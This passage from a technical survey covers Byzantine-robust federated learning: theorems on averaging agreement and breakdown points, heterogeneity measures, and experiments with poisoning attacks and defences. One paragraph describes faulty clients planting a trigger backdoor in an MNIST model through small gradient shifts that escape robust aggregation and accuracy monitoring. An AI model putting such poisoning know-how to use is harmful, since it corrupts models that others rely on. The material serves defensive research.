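Cambus and colleagues also trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits with ten clients, some of which reversed the sign of their gradients. When the data were evenly distributed, both MDA and a rule that satisfies box validity reached over 90% accuracy, even with three faulty clients. Both did much worse when each client had examples of only two digits. With one faulty client, MDA reached 82% and the box rule 76%. With two, the box rule reached 57% and MDA became unstable. With three, neither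 rule converged. MDA's better approximation factor therefore did not guarantee better training. The experiment covered only one task and one attack, so it provides little evidence about which rule is better in general.

### Averaging agreement

All of this still relies on a server. El-Mhamdi and colleagues remove it in a demanding setting where every client keeps its own copy of the model, no client knows which others are honest, and the network may delay any message for any finite time. Clients' data may also differ.

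They define a new problem, averaging agreement, that asks for less than approximate agreement. Let h = n−f be the number of honest clients, x their starting vectors and y the vectors they end up with. Write x̄ and ȳ for the averages of these vectors, and Δ for the diameter, the largest distance between two honest clients' vectors. An algorithm solves averaging agreement if there is a constant C such that, for any whole number N that the clients choose,

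Δ(y) ≤ Δ(x) / 2ᴺ  and  ‖ȳ − x̄‖ ≤ C · Δ(x)

The first condition lets clients get as close to each other as they like by choosing a larger N. The second limits how far faulty clients can move the average of the honest clients' vectors. For algorithms that use randomness, both conditions apply to expected squared distances. The vectors are allowed to leave the convex hull, so the number of clients no longer has to grow with the number of parameters.

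### Why learning is as hard as averaging

The main theorem of El-Mhamdi and colleagues is that averaging agreement and learning without a server are equivalent. They define learning as honest clients ending up with nearly identical models, where the gradient of the honest clients' average error, taken at the average of these models, has length at most about C·K. K measures heterogeneity as the largest difference between two honest clients' true gradients at the same model, and the theorem assumes it is greater than zero.

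One half of the proof turns any algorithm for averaging agreement into a learning algorithm. All clients start from the same model. In round t:

1. Each client computes a gradient on its own data.
2. The clients run averaging agreement on the gradients, with N large enough to shrink their diameter by a factor of at least t.
3. Each client changes its model using its own result from step 2.
4. The clients run averaging agreement again, now on the models, and at least halve their diameter.

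The last step makes the diameter of the models shrink roughly in proportion to 1/t. Without it, the models would drift apart, and clients would soon be computing gradients at such different models that one client's gradient would be of no use to another. When the models are close, their average moves almost as if a single machine were training it, except that faulty clients can shift each gradient step by up to C times the diameter of the honest gradients. That gradient diameter is about K once the models are close and each client uses enough examples to suppress the noise. Training makes progress as long as the true gradient is longer than the possible shift, which is why the guarantee is C·K.

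The other half uses a learning algorithm to solve averaging agreement. Each client j gets the error function ½‖θ − xⱼ‖², where θ is the model's parameters and xⱼ is the client's starting vector. The gradient of this function is θ − xⱼ, so at every θ the gradients of two clients differ by the difference between their vectors, and K equals Δ(x). The gradient of the average error is θ − x̄, where x̄ is the honest average. A learning algorithm that reduces the length of this gradient to at most about C·K therefore finds a point within about C·Δ(x) of x̄.

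This second half makes the theorem useful for proving limits, because anything impossible for averaging agreement is also impossible for learning, whatever the training method.

If all clients share one data distribution, K is zero and a separate theorem applies. The clients can then make the gradient as small as they like, provided they use more examples per gradient as training proceeds. They can also skip the agreement on gradients.

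### Two algorithms

El-Mhamdi and colleagues give two algorithms for averaging agreement. In both, clients repeatedly exchange vectors, combine the ones they receive, and start the next exchange from the result.

The first uses MDA to combine the vectors and requires at least n = 6f+1 clients. With 6f or fewer, faulty clients can keep the honest ones from converging as fast as the definition requires. A faster variant needs 7f+1 clients. In this variant, each client discards the f vectors least like its own instead of examining every group.

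The second algorithm works with 3f+1 clients and uses reliable broadcast, a protocol that prevents a faulty client from getting two honest clients to accept different vectors from it. A further exchange of messages ensures that any two honest clients have at least n−f vectors in common. Each client then takes the coordinate-wise trimmed mean. With four clients and f = 1, every exchange at least halves the largest difference between honest clients in each parameter. With 100 clients and f = 33, the guaranteed reduction is only about 3%.

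No algorithm can guarantee agreement among 3f clients if f of them may be faulty. Suppose there are three clients, one of them faulty. Honest client A starts with 0 and honest client B with 1, and the network delays the messages between them. The faulty client sends 0 to A and 1 to B. A cannot wait for B, since B might be the faulty client and never answer. For all A can tell, every honest client started with 0, in which case Δ(x) is zero and A has to output 0. By the same reasoning, B has to output 1, so they fail to agree. Without a trusted server, the generals' bound of 3f+1 therefore applies again, even though the clients need only approximate agreement.

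The algorithm that tolerates more faulty clients has a weaker guarantee. For 100 clients, the formulas of El-Mhamdi and colleagues give these values of C:

| f | Lower limit for any algorithm | MDA | Trimmed mean with reliable broadcast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.69 | 4.2 |
| 33 | 0.99 | not applicable | 16 |

With a value of 4.2, faulty clients might move the average by more than four times the largest distance between two honest vectors. The trimmed mean keeps each parameter within the range of the honest values, so it satisfies box validity, but in a large model the diagonal of the box can be many times longer than that distance. For learning, the algorithm with this value guarantees only a gradient no longer than about 4.2K, which is a poor result if clients' data differ much.

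### What asynchrony costs

An example with ten clients and f = 1 shows where the table's lower limit of 2f/h comes from. Seven honest clients start with 0 and two with 1, so the honest average is 2/9. The faulty client sends 0, and the network delays one of the two clients that hold 1. A client that holds 0 can wait for only nine vectors, including its own, because the tenth may never arrive, so it sees eight zeros and one 1.

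A faulty client could have sent that single 1 while all honest clients hold 0, so the client that sees it must output 0, and the other honest clients must then end up close to 0 too. The honest average has moved by 2/9, which is 2f/h times the diameter of 1, and the two honest clients with unusual values have had no influence. El-Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that such filtering may discard minorities.

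If messages arrived by a known deadline, each client would see both values of 1 and could conclude that at least one came from an honest client. The lower limit would then fall to f/h, so unlimited delays double the smallest error that an algorithm can guarantee. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also state that with deadlines, the MDA algorithm needs only 4f+1 clients and the trimmed-mean algorithm 2f+1. They do not prove the second figure in detail. It presumably depends on signatures, since Lamport and colleagues showed that without signatures, even approximate agreement needs 3f+1 participants.

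The algorithms also need much more communication than plain averaging. El-Mhamdi and colleagues measured how many updates per second ten machines processed with f = 1, compared with machines that simply sent each other their updates and averaged them. For large image-recognition models, the MDA algorithm was at most 1.7 times slower when all machines were assumed to have the same data distribution. The slowdown nearly tripled without that assumption. The trimmed-mean algorithm was more than ten times slower, and dropping the assumption doubled its slowdown. Slowdowns were greater for small models. The tests ran on a cluster with fast connections and did not include an attack.

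### Why the models need not be identical

El-Mhamdi and colleagues conclude that exact consensus is unnecessary for learning. Their proof assumes that gradients change smoothly, meaning that the gradients of two nearby models differ by at most a constant times the distance between the models. A client whose model differs slightly from the others' can therefore still compute a useful gradient.

Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in 1985 that no deterministic protocol can guarantee exact consensus if messages may take arbitrarily long and even one participant may crash. Castro and Liskov avoid this limit by assuming that delays do not grow forever. Averaging agreement has the practical advantage of not needing that assumption, because clients only have to keep reducing the distance between their values, not settle on one exact value.

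The claim covers only the quality of the trained model. Clients may want identical copies for other reasons, such as to record a single official version, as some blockchain prototypes do. Cambus and colleagues (2025) point out that clients in a network with known deadlines can get identical copies if they use a Byzantine agreement protocol to agree on the full set of updates and then all apply the same rule to it.

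## Proofs for clients whose data differ

Suppose the server wants the average of one number held by each honest client. Five clients report 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10, and up to two of them may be faulty. If the two clients that report 10 are faulty, the honest average is 0. If two of the clients that report 0 are faulty, the honest clients hold 0, 10 and 10, and their average is about 6.7. The server receives the same five numbers in both cases, so it gives the same answer, and any answer is wrong by at least 3.3 in one of them.

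An honest majority is enough only if honest reports cluster around one value, as they do when all clients share one data distribution. If 600 clients report 0, 400 report 10 and up to 400 are faulty, the honest average is 0 when the faulty clients are the 400 reporting 10, and about 6.7 when they are 400 of those reporting 0. Honest clients form a majority in both cases. Adding clients does not help if the proportions stay the same.

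More computation does not help either, because the server already has the exact numbers and they are the same in both cases. More examples would reduce noise in the reports, but here the true values themselves differ. Asking the clients more questions also fails, because a faulty client can invent records and answer exactly as an honest client with those records would.

### Minimising the honest clients' loss

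A client's loss is the model's error on that client's data. Without faults, the server looks for the model with the lowest average loss over all n clients. This goal makes no sense when some clients are faulty, because a faulty client can send anything and need not have any real data. In *Robust Distributed Learning*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) therefore use the now-standard goal of minimising the average loss of the honest clients only.

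This goal is a validity condition, and it is better for clients with unusual data than the approach of Blanchard and colleagues, who counted a skewed sample as a fault. An honest children's hospital now counts as much as any other hospital, and a server that ignores it makes an error.

Even this goal cannot be met without some limit on how much honest clients differ. If a client holding the number xᵢ in the opening example has the loss ½(θ − xᵢ)², where θ is the model's single parameter, then the honest average minimises the honest loss. If the two large reports are 10 million instead of 10, the unavoidable error grows to 3.3 million. Any guarantee must therefore depend on a measure of heterogeneity.

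### Gradient dissimilarity

Write Lᵢ(θ) for the loss of client i, L̄(θ) for the average loss of the honest clients and h for their number, n−f. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient. Honest clients satisfy (G,B)-gradient dissimilarity if, for every θ,

(1/h) Σᵢ ‖∇Lᵢ(θ) − ∇L̄(θ)‖² ≤ G² + B² · ‖∇L̄(θ)‖²

where the sum runs over the honest clients. The left side is the average squared difference between a client's gradient and the honest average.

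G limits the disagreement that remains at the best model. The average gradient is zero there, but individual gradients need not be, so a children's hospital might still push a parameter down while general hospitals push it up. B limits how fast disagreement grows as the model moves away from the best one.

Earlier analyses set B to zero, so that one limit applied to every model. El-Mhamdi and colleagues used such a limit, K, for learning without a server. A fixed limit suits the opening example, where two clients' gradients differ by the same amount at every θ, but it fails for ordinary linear regression. Allouah and colleagues give an example with two clients that hold one record each and a model that predicts an outcome by multiplying an input by θ. The first client's record has input 1 and outcome 0, so its gradient is θ. The second client's record has input 0 and outcome 1, so θ does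 not affect the prediction and the gradient is 0. The average gradient is θ/2, and the average squared difference from it is θ²/4, which exceeds any fixed limit if θ is large enough. But this average squared difference always equals the square of the average gradient, so the two clients satisfy the condition with G = 0 and B = 1.

The second client's data contain no information about θ. Similarly, a hospital whose patients are all the same age cannot learn from its records how risk changes with age. B has to be large when some clients' data contain much more information about a parameter than others' do.

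### The breakdown point

Allouah and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a bounded error unless

f/n < 1 / (2 + B²)

The right-hand side is the breakdown point, the fraction of faulty clients at or above which the guarantee is impossible. It is one half if B is 0, one third if B is 1, and one sixth if B is 2. Below the breakdown point, the excess loss (the honest loss of the trained model minus the lowest possible honest loss) can still be as large as

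(1/8μ) · f / (n − (2+B²)f) · G²

or larger, whatever the algorithm. Here μ measures how sharply the honest loss curves, and the theorem covers bowl-shaped losses. For other losses, a similar limit applies to the squared length of the gradient.

For ten clients, the factor f / (n − (2+B²)f) takes these values:

| f | B = 0 | B = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | no bound possible |

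When B = 1, increasing the number of faulty clients, f, from two to three multiplies the smallest error that an algorithm can guarantee by six. With four faulty clients, no algorithm can guarantee a bound on the error. When f = 2 and G is held fixed, raising B from 0 to 1 increases the smallest guaranteed error by half.

The opening example meets the limit exactly. If the honest clients hold 0, 10 and 10, then G² = 22.2, B = 0 and μ = 1, so the formula gives an excess loss of 5.6. An answer of 3.3, halfway between the two possible averages, has an excess loss of ½ · 3.3², which is also 5.6.

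### Why uninformative data lower the breakdown point

Suppose ten hospitals estimate one parameter, and up to f = 4 of them may be faulty. Four hospitals have records that give an estimate of 0, and another four have records that give 5. The other two have records that are irrelevant to the parameter, so their gradients are always zero. Either group of four may be faulty, and the server cannot tell which, because the only hospitals that are honest in both cases are the two with zero gradients. If the second group's value is 5,000 instead of 5, the server's error grows in proportion.

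These hospitals nevertheless satisfy the condition with B = 1 and G = 0. In either case, four of the six honest hospitals send the same gradient and two send zero, so their average squared difference from their mean gradient is half the squared mean gradient.

The same calculation for any n and f gives the breakdown point. If f honest clients send the same gradient and the other n−2f honest clients send zero, the average squared difference is (n−2f)/f times the squared average gradient. The condition allows this if B² is at least (n−2f)/f, or equivalently if f/n is at least 1/(2+B²).

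With ten clients and f = 3, the ratio is 4/3, so B = 1 rules the situation out. The four clients in the middle must then have some information about the parameter. The proof by Allouah and colleagues covers this case with three groups of clients, whose losses are

- (α/2)‖θ − z‖² for the first f clients,
- (1/2K)‖θ‖² for the n−2f clients in the middle,
- (α/2)‖θ‖² for the last f clients.

The last group is faulty in the first scenario, and the first group is faulty in the second. The server receives the same gradients in both, so it cannot tell which group is faulty. The best model is between 0 and z in the first scenario and is 0 in the second. The larger K is, the flatter the middle group's losses are and the closer the first scenario's best model is to z. Whatever model the server outputs, its distance from at least one of the two best models is at least half the distance between them.

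The rest of the proof consists of finding the most harmful values of α, K and z that the condition permits. For n = 10, f = 3 and B = 1, the losses of the outer groups curve eight times as sharply as those of the middle group. Three of the seven honest clients then move the best model six sevenths of the way to z. At or above the breakdown point, K can be arbitrarily large and the distance to z can grow with it, so the error has no limit.

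### How close known rules come

To show that the limit is nearly the best possible, Allouah and colleagues describe an aggregation rule by a single number κ. For any group of n−f updates, the squared distance between the rule's output and the group's average must be at most κ times the group's variance. The server never needs to know which group is the honest one. If it uses such a rule in ordinary gradient descent, and κB² is less than 1, the average squared gradient over the training run falls to at most

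κG² / (1 − κB²)

plus a term that vanishes as training continues. No rule can have a κ below f/(n−2f). Inserting this value gives the same expression as the lower limit, and the same breakdown point, with a constant that is four times as large.

Nobody has found a rule with exactly this κ. Several rules get within a constant factor of it if the server first averages each update with its nearest neighbours. Their error is of the right order, but they tolerate a smaller fraction of faulty clients. If κ were twice the ideal value and B were 1, the guarantee would hold only while fewer than a quarter of clients were faulty, instead of a third. Heterogeneity also slows training by a factor of up to 1/(1 − κB²) in this analysis, and nobody knows yet whether that slowdown is unavoidable.

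Allouah and colleagues trained a simple classifier of handwritten digits with ten honest clients, each of which held examples of only one digit. All four rules they tried failed once more than a quarter of the clients were faulty. The researchers present the theorem as the first formal explanation of such early failures. The explanation is plausible, but we can't tell from this experiment whether the failures came from a limit on all algorithms or from the weakness of these four rules, whose κ is not ideal.

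### Redundancy among clients

*Resilience in Collaborative Optimization* (2020) proves that the honest clients' best model can be found exactly, despite f faulty clients, if and only if any n−2f honest clients determine the same best model as all the honest clients together. Gupta and Vaidya identified this condition in 2020 and named it 2f-redundancy.

The condition is sufficient because the server can search for a group of n−f clients in which every subgroup of n−2f has the same best model as the whole group. The honest clients form such a group, so the search succeeds. Any group the server finds contains at least n−2f honest clients, whose best model is also the best model for all the honest clients. The group's best model is therefore the right one, even if some of its members are faulty.

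The 2f-redundancy condition is the closest counterpart to replicated inputs. In state machine replication, any single correct replica gives the right output. Under 2f-redundancy, single clients may hold different data, but every large enough group must give the same answer. Suppose ten sensors locate an object on a map and f is 2. Five measure its east–west position exactly and five its north–south position. Any six sensors include at least one of each kind, so any six honest ones determine the object's position. If only four sensors measured north–south position, the condition would fail, because a group of six could consist entirely of east–west sensors. Two faulty north–south sensors could then produce a tie with the two honest ones.

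The condition is plausible when sensors observe the same object, or when a data centre operator can give the same records to several machines. It also holds if all clients share one data distribution and have enough data to make noise negligible. *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Federated Local SGD under 2f-Redundancy* (2021) notes that it can hold even when distributions differ, as long as the data of n−2f honest clients are enough to solve the whole problem.

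That proviso is a serious restriction in federated learning, because it means that losing any f honest clients would not change the best model. If losses are smooth, every honest client's gradient must be zero at that model, since removing a client with a nonzero gradient would shift the optimum. With four hospitals and f = 1, any two of them would have to produce the same model as any three. A children's hospital among general hospitals would violate this because it contributes something the others lack.

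Exact redundancy also fails under a little noise, so Liu and colleagues allow the best model for any n−2f clients to differ by up to a distance ρ from the best model for any n−f clients that include them. They prove that no deterministic algorithm can guarantee an error below the smallest such ρ, and that an error of 2ρ is always achievable. In the opening example, ρ is 6.7, twice the error calculated there, because the faulty clients could do more harm by sending −10. The server would then receive −10, −10, 0, 10 and 10, and the honest average could be either 6.7 or −6.7.

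Every set of clients satisfies the relaxed condition for some ρ, so what matters in practice is the size of ρ. Gupta, Liu and Vaidya (2021), in *Redundancy in cost functions for Byzantine fault-tolerant federated learning*, give the example of image classifiers trained by clients who may hold different pictures, all of deer. The same slides extend the condition to slow clients. If the server may also have to proceed without r honest clients, any n−2f−r clients must nearly determine the best model. With ten clients, f = 2 and r = 2, any four must nearly determine it.

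### Whether G and B can be measured

To use these theorems, an operator needs values for G and B, which both depend on the gradients of honest clients. A server that knew which clients were honest could average their updates. If it doesn't know, faulty clients can distort any estimate of G and B that includes their reports.

For a given model, the server can compute the variance of every group of n−f updates. The honest group is one of these, so its variance lies between the smallest and the largest, which are 0 and 22.2 in the opening example. The lower limit is useful because the honest clients must disagree at least that much, but the upper limit isn't, because faulty clients can raise it as far as they like by sending extreme values.

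Allouah and colleagues call G and B "difficult to compute" because the condition must hold for every possible model, so trusted clients do not entirely solve the problem. To estimate G and B for the digit classifier, they trained it without faulty clients and measured disagreement at 101 points on a straight line between the trained model and a very distant one. They then chose the pair of values that gave the smallest error bound. Disagreement may be greater away from that line, so the true bound may be worse. For convex losses, they also prove that B² need not exceed 2L/μ − 1, where L is the greatest curvature of any honest client's loss. If L is ten times μ, this gives B² = 19 and a breakdown point of about 5%, but the clients may satisfy the condition with a much smaller B.

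The objection matters more for the guarantee than for the impossibility result. An operator needs to know f, but not G or B, to run gradient descent with a robust rule, and the error bound holds whatever values of G and B the honest clients have. Without those values, however, the operator cannot calculate the bound or confirm that f is below the breakdown point. Consensus has a similar difficulty with f, but its operators can at least consult statistics on component failures. G and B depend on who takes part and on the type of model, so figures from one deployment may not apply to the next.

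The breakdown point is also not a property of a particular group of clients, because the same data may satisfy the condition with a large G and a small B, or the reverse. The theorem shows that some groups of clients with the given values make every algorithm fail, but not that all such groups do.

### Personal model heads

If clients disagree because their correct models differ, the server could let each client keep its own model. In the opening example, each client would keep its own number, and nobody would have to choose between 0 and 10. But then the clients would learn nothing from one another. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise that divides the model into a shared representation, which turns raw data into useful features, and a personal head for each client, which is a final layer that turns those features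 into predictions.

In every round, each client does the following:

1. It receives the current shared representation and fits its own head to a batch of its data.
2. It computes a gradient for the representation on a second batch.
3. It adds this gradient to a running average and sends the result to the server.

The server combines the running averages with a robust rule and updates the representation. The heads stay with the clients.

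If the four hospitals' parameter for age belongs to the personal head, the children's hospital can keep its value of −0.40 while the others keep positive values, and it never sends that value to the server. The hospitals still have to agree on how to compute features from patient records.

Toso and colleagues prove that, once the heads fit, the honest clients' gradients for the representation differ only because of noise and errors in the representation itself. So their error bound has no term like G² that remains no matter how long the clients train or how much data they have. One term depends on the number of examples per client, and adding clients does not reduce it if the fraction of faulty ones stays the same. Clients with few records, such as phones, would benefit least.

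The proof needs strong assumptions. One representation must suit all honest clients, so that each client's outcomes equal its own linear head applied to the shared features, plus noise. The heads must differ enough to reveal the whole representation, and each client must fit its head exactly and draw new data in every round. If children's records require different features, the first assumption fails and the earlier ambiguity returns. Personal heads move some of the heterogeneity to a part of the model where clients need not agree, but they do not refute the impossibility result.

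### Differential privacy as well as robustness

Updates can leak private data, and differential privacy limits the leak by adding random noise. It requires that changing one person's or one client's data barely changes the probability of any published result. The parameter ε limits this change, and smaller values give more privacy. A second parameter, δ, allows a small probability of exceeding that limit.

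Privacy and robustness conflict because a robust rule looks for updates that stand out, while the noise added for privacy is meant to stop any client from standing out. Many earlier proofs that combined the two assumed that gradients never exceed a fixed length, which is false even for a parabola. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. Its method shortens long updates before adding noise and uses running averages to limit the resulting distortion. The proof requires smooth losses and well-behaved gradient noise, but no trusted data at the server.

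Islamov and colleagues' bound still contains a constant for how much honest clients' gradients differ, so these differences still weaken the guarantee even under the less restrictive assumptions. They also point out that the published guarantee for DP-BREM, an earlier private method, is better than the known lower limit allows. They attribute this to an unrealistic assumption that the honest clients' running averages are independent draws from one distribution.

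Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, ask what the combination must cost at a minimum. They protect a client's entire data set instead of a single record, and assume a trusted server that adds the noise. For a model with d parameters, they prove that the expected squared gradient of the honest loss is at least of the order of

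(f/n) · G² + (1 + f/n) · d · G² · log(1/δ) / (ε²(n−f)²)

The first term is the error introduced by robustness, and the second is mainly the error introduced by privacy, which faulty clients increase by a factor of 1 + f/n. Suppose 10% of clients are faulty, the model has a million parameters, ε is 0.5 and δ is one in a million. Ignoring constant factors, the privacy term is about 0.75G² with 10,000 clients and 0.0075G² with 100,000. The robustness term is 0.1G² in both cases. A large population can therefore make the privacy term small, but it does not help the server tell unusual clients from faulty ones.

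The proof again uses groups of clients, any of which could be honest. Each group's average data either points in one of two opposite directions or is neutral, and a private algorithm cannot reliably tell the possible combinations apart. For bowl-shaped losses, Xiang and colleagues give an algorithm whose lasting error is of the same order as the limit. The server mixes each client's update with the previous round's noisy result before applying a robust rule. This reduces each client's influence, so the server can hide that influence with less noise.

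## Experiments with attacks hidden in honest variation

The proofs establish that a server can't always tell a faulty client from an unusual one, but they rely on worst cases and don't show how much an actual attack would reduce accuracy. Researchers measure that by training a model on a standard dataset while some of the clients attack. A successful attack shows that the aggregation rule is unsafe in that setup, but the rule may still be vulnerable to a better attack if this one fails.

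Most of these tests use MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Both have ten classes, so random guessing is right about 10% of the time.

Three attacks from 2019 and 2020 exploit the differences between honest updates. The accuracy figures from those years are out of date because they describe the defences of the time, but researchers still use the attacks to test new rules.

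### Small shifts within the normal spread

Robust rules are designed to detect faulty updates by their distance from the honest ones. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) showed in *A Little Is Enough* that faulty clients can do great harm with updates that stay close to the honest ones. For each parameter, the faulty clients estimate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the honest values, and all send μ + zσ for some small z. When all clients' data come from the same distribution, the faulty clients can make a good enough estimate from their own data, without seeing the honest updates. The shift is small, but it affects every parameter and recurs in every round.

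The coordinate-wise median fails if a few honest clients send values further out than the faulty ones do. With 50 clients, 24 of them faulty, two such honest clients and the faulty ones form a majority of 26, and the faulty value becomes the median. By Baruch and colleagues' formula, two such honest clients can be expected as long as the faulty clients shift each parameter by no more than 1.75 standard deviations.

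Krum fails for a different reason. If honest values vary independently, two honest updates differ by an average squared distance of 2σ² per parameter. An honest update and a faulty one with z = 1 also differ by 2σ² on average, half from the honest client's noise and half from the shift. But the faulty updates are identical, so each has several neighbours at distance zero, and Krum gives them the lowest scores.

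Baruch and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model with 51 clients, a fifth of them faulty, and z = 1. Without an attack, the model reached 59.6%. They report how far accuracy dropped under each rule, and these drops must be relative, since a loss of 66 percentage points from 59.6% is impossible. (Bulyan runs Krum repeatedly to select a set of updates and then takes a kind of trimmed mean of them.)

| Rule | Reported drop | Accuracy under attack |
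|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 28% | about 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | about 33% |
| Bulyan | 52% | about 29% |
| Krum | 66% | about 20% |

On MNIST, the model reached 96.1% accuracy without an attack. With 12 of 51 clients faulty and z = 1.5, the four rules finished in the same order. Averaging did best because the honest clients dilute the shift, but it is still no defence, since one client that sends an extreme vector controls the average. Baruch and colleagues suggest that an attacker who doesn't know the server's rule could have one client send an extreme vector and the rest send small shifts.

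Even smaller shifts can plant a backdoor, a hidden response to a chosen trigger. With z = 0.2, the faulty clients trained the MNIST model to classify any digit with a bright square in the corner as a zero. The backdoor worked at least 99.9% of the time under Krum, Bulyan and the trimmed mean, and accuracy on normal images fell by less than one percentage point. A server that monitors only overall accuracy would probably not detect the backdoor.

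### Reversing the direction of training

The guarantees for Krum and the median weaken late in training, when the gradient is small. The combined update can then be close to the true gradient and still point the opposite way, making the inner product of the two negative. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) exploit this weakness in *Fall of Empires*.

In their attack, every faulty client sends −ε times the average of the honest updates. A large ε works against the median. Suppose three honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and two faulty ones send −4 and −2. The median is then −0.1, although the honest average is 0.1. A small ε works against Krum. If six honest clients send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three faulty ones all send −0.1, Krum picks −0.1, because the three identical values have zero distance between them and lie close to the lowest honest ones.

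Blanchard and colleagues had also tested Krum against a reversed gradient, but a very long one, which Krum withstands. Xie and colleagues broke both the median and Krum on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, of which 12 were faulty for the median and 11 for Krum. These are the largest numbers of faulty clients the rules are supposed to tolerate, so the experiment provides little evidence about attacks with fewer.

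A more recent test uses fewer faulty clients and stronger rules. Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar (2025), in *PRODIGY*, trained a CIFAR-10 model with ten clients, three of them faulty. In the runs with differing data, they divided the photographs so that a few clients held most of the examples of each class. Before applying Krum or the median, the server mixed each update with its nearest neighbours, a remedy described below. The attackers searched for the most damaging z or ε within a fixed range. Accuracies are in per cent:

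| Data | Rule | No attack | Small shifts | Reversal, ε up to 0.1 | Reversal, ε up to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Averaging | 78.3 | 10.1 | 75.1 | 10.0 |
| Shared | Median | 78.5 | 10.0 | 72.3 | 77.5 |
| Shared | Krum | 78.3 | 10.0 | 72.2 | 77.4 |
| Differing | Averaging | 59.3 | 10.0 | 54.1 | 10.0 |
| Differing | Median | 60.0 | 10.0 | 23.4 | 57.1 |
| Differing | Krum | 59.6 | 10.0 | 16.6 | 57.3 |

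The weak reversal lowers the robust rules' accuracy by about six points when clients share a distribution and by about 40 when they don't. It affects averaging so little that a server would have been better off with no defence. The small shifts reduce every rule to random guessing, even when clients share a distribution. Averaging had held up best against them in 2019, but here the attackers control 30% of the clients and may choose a larger z.

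### Copying an honest client

In the mimic attack, every faulty client copies the update of one honest client. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) introduced the attack for clients whose data differ. No test of a single message can expose the faulty clients, because each sends exactly what an honest client sent. The server might notice the duplicates, but it could not tell the original from the copies, and a little noise would disguise the copies.

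Suppose six honest clients send +1 and five send −1. The average is 0.09 and the median is 1. If two faulty clients join and copy a client that sends −1, the average falls only slightly, to −0.08, but the median falls to −1.

Karimireddy and colleagues tried this on MNIST with 25 clients, five of them faulty. They compared accuracy under attack on shared data and when each honest client held only one or a few of the digits. With averaging, accuracy barely changed, from 93.2% to 92.7%. It fell from 92.9% to 78.9% with the geometric median, from 90.8% to 64.3% with the coordinate-wise median, and from 90.4% to 37.3% with Krum. The attack therefore does little by itself, but becomes harmful when the rule has to select among honest clients whose updates differ.

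One robust rule, centred clipping, did almost as well as averaging, with 91.5% on differing data. It starts from a guess, such as the previous round's result, caps the length of each client's deviation from that guess, and averages the capped deviations. This limits every client's influence without dropping any client.

### When nobody attacks

In the example with +1 and −1, the median was far from the average even before the faulty clients joined. Karimireddy and colleagues measured this effect with 20 clients, all honest. They thinned MNIST so that each digit had a fraction of the examples of the digit before it. When they assigned the examples to clients at random, every rule came within about one percentage point of averaging's 98.8%. When they divided the examples by digit, averaging still reached 98.8%, but Krum fell to 89.9%, the geometric median to 82.6% and the coordinate-wise median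 to 80.4%.

In these runs the model had learned only the two or three most common digits. It can score 80% or 90% that way only if the test images are as unevenly distributed as the training images, so you can't tell from the overall score that it misclassified almost all the rare digits. The clients holding those digits are like the children's hospital, and the rules discarded their contribution. Computing each gradient from more samples didn't help, as expected from the proofs.

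This result bears on the fourth assumption of consensus, that a participant is either correct or arbitrarily faulty. All 20 clients were correct in this sense, so a consensus protocol would not have counted any of them as faulty. Blanco-Justicia, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems*, follow Blanchard and colleagues in treating clients with legitimately different data as a source of "defective" updates. An operator who accepts that classification has to count such clients towards f, and a varied enough population could then exceed the limit without any attackers.

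### Momentum and bucketing

Client momentum reduces the noise in which faulty clients hide. Each client keeps a running average of its gradients and sends that instead of the latest one:

mₜ = β · mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β) · gₜ

Here gₜ is the gradient in round t, and β is usually 0.9, so momentum averages over roughly the last ten gradients. Ergisi and colleagues tested momentum against the small-shift attack. They used the median with mixing, and clients took ten local steps per round. Momentum raised accuracy from 57.8% to 80.6% on shared data, but only from 11.7% to 15.9% on differing data. It averages out random errors but not the differences between clients' data. Allouah and colleagues draw the same conclusion about noise reduction in general.

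Bucketing, which Karimireddy and colleagues proposed, reduces the differences between clients. In every round the server:

1. puts the updates in random order,
2. divides them into buckets of s updates each,
3. averages each bucket, and
4. applies a robust rule to the bucket averages.

Chen and colleagues had also averaged groups of updates, but to reduce noise. Here the purpose is to blend clients of different kinds, so that each average is more typical of the whole population. With buckets of two, accuracies in the two MNIST experiments on differing data changed as follows, in per cent:

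| Rule | No attacker | With buckets | Mimic attack | With buckets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 98.8 | 98.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 91.5 | 92.6 |
| Geometric median | 82.6 | 97.3 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4 | 95.6 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Krum | 89.9 | 93.3 | 37.3 | 53.2 |

Bucketing restores most of what the two medians had lost when nobody attacked, so the model now learns rare digits. However, one faulty update spoils a whole bucket. If five of 25 clients are faulty, up to five of the 13 buckets are spoiled, which raises the faulty share from 20% to as much as 38%. Karimireddy and colleagues' proof for Krum requires this share to stay below a quarter, so the proof does not cover this test, and Krum's 53% is not surprising.

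*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) also objects that a random draw may put similar clients in the same bucket, in which case the buckets differ as much as the clients did. Bucketing helps on average, but it can't guarantee an improvement in any given round, and attackers can do the most damage in the rounds where it fails.

### Nearest-neighbour mixing

Nearest-neighbour mixing removes the randomness. The server replaces each update with the average of that update and its n−f−1 nearest neighbours and then applies a robust rule. The server must compute the distance between every pair of updates, as in Krum.

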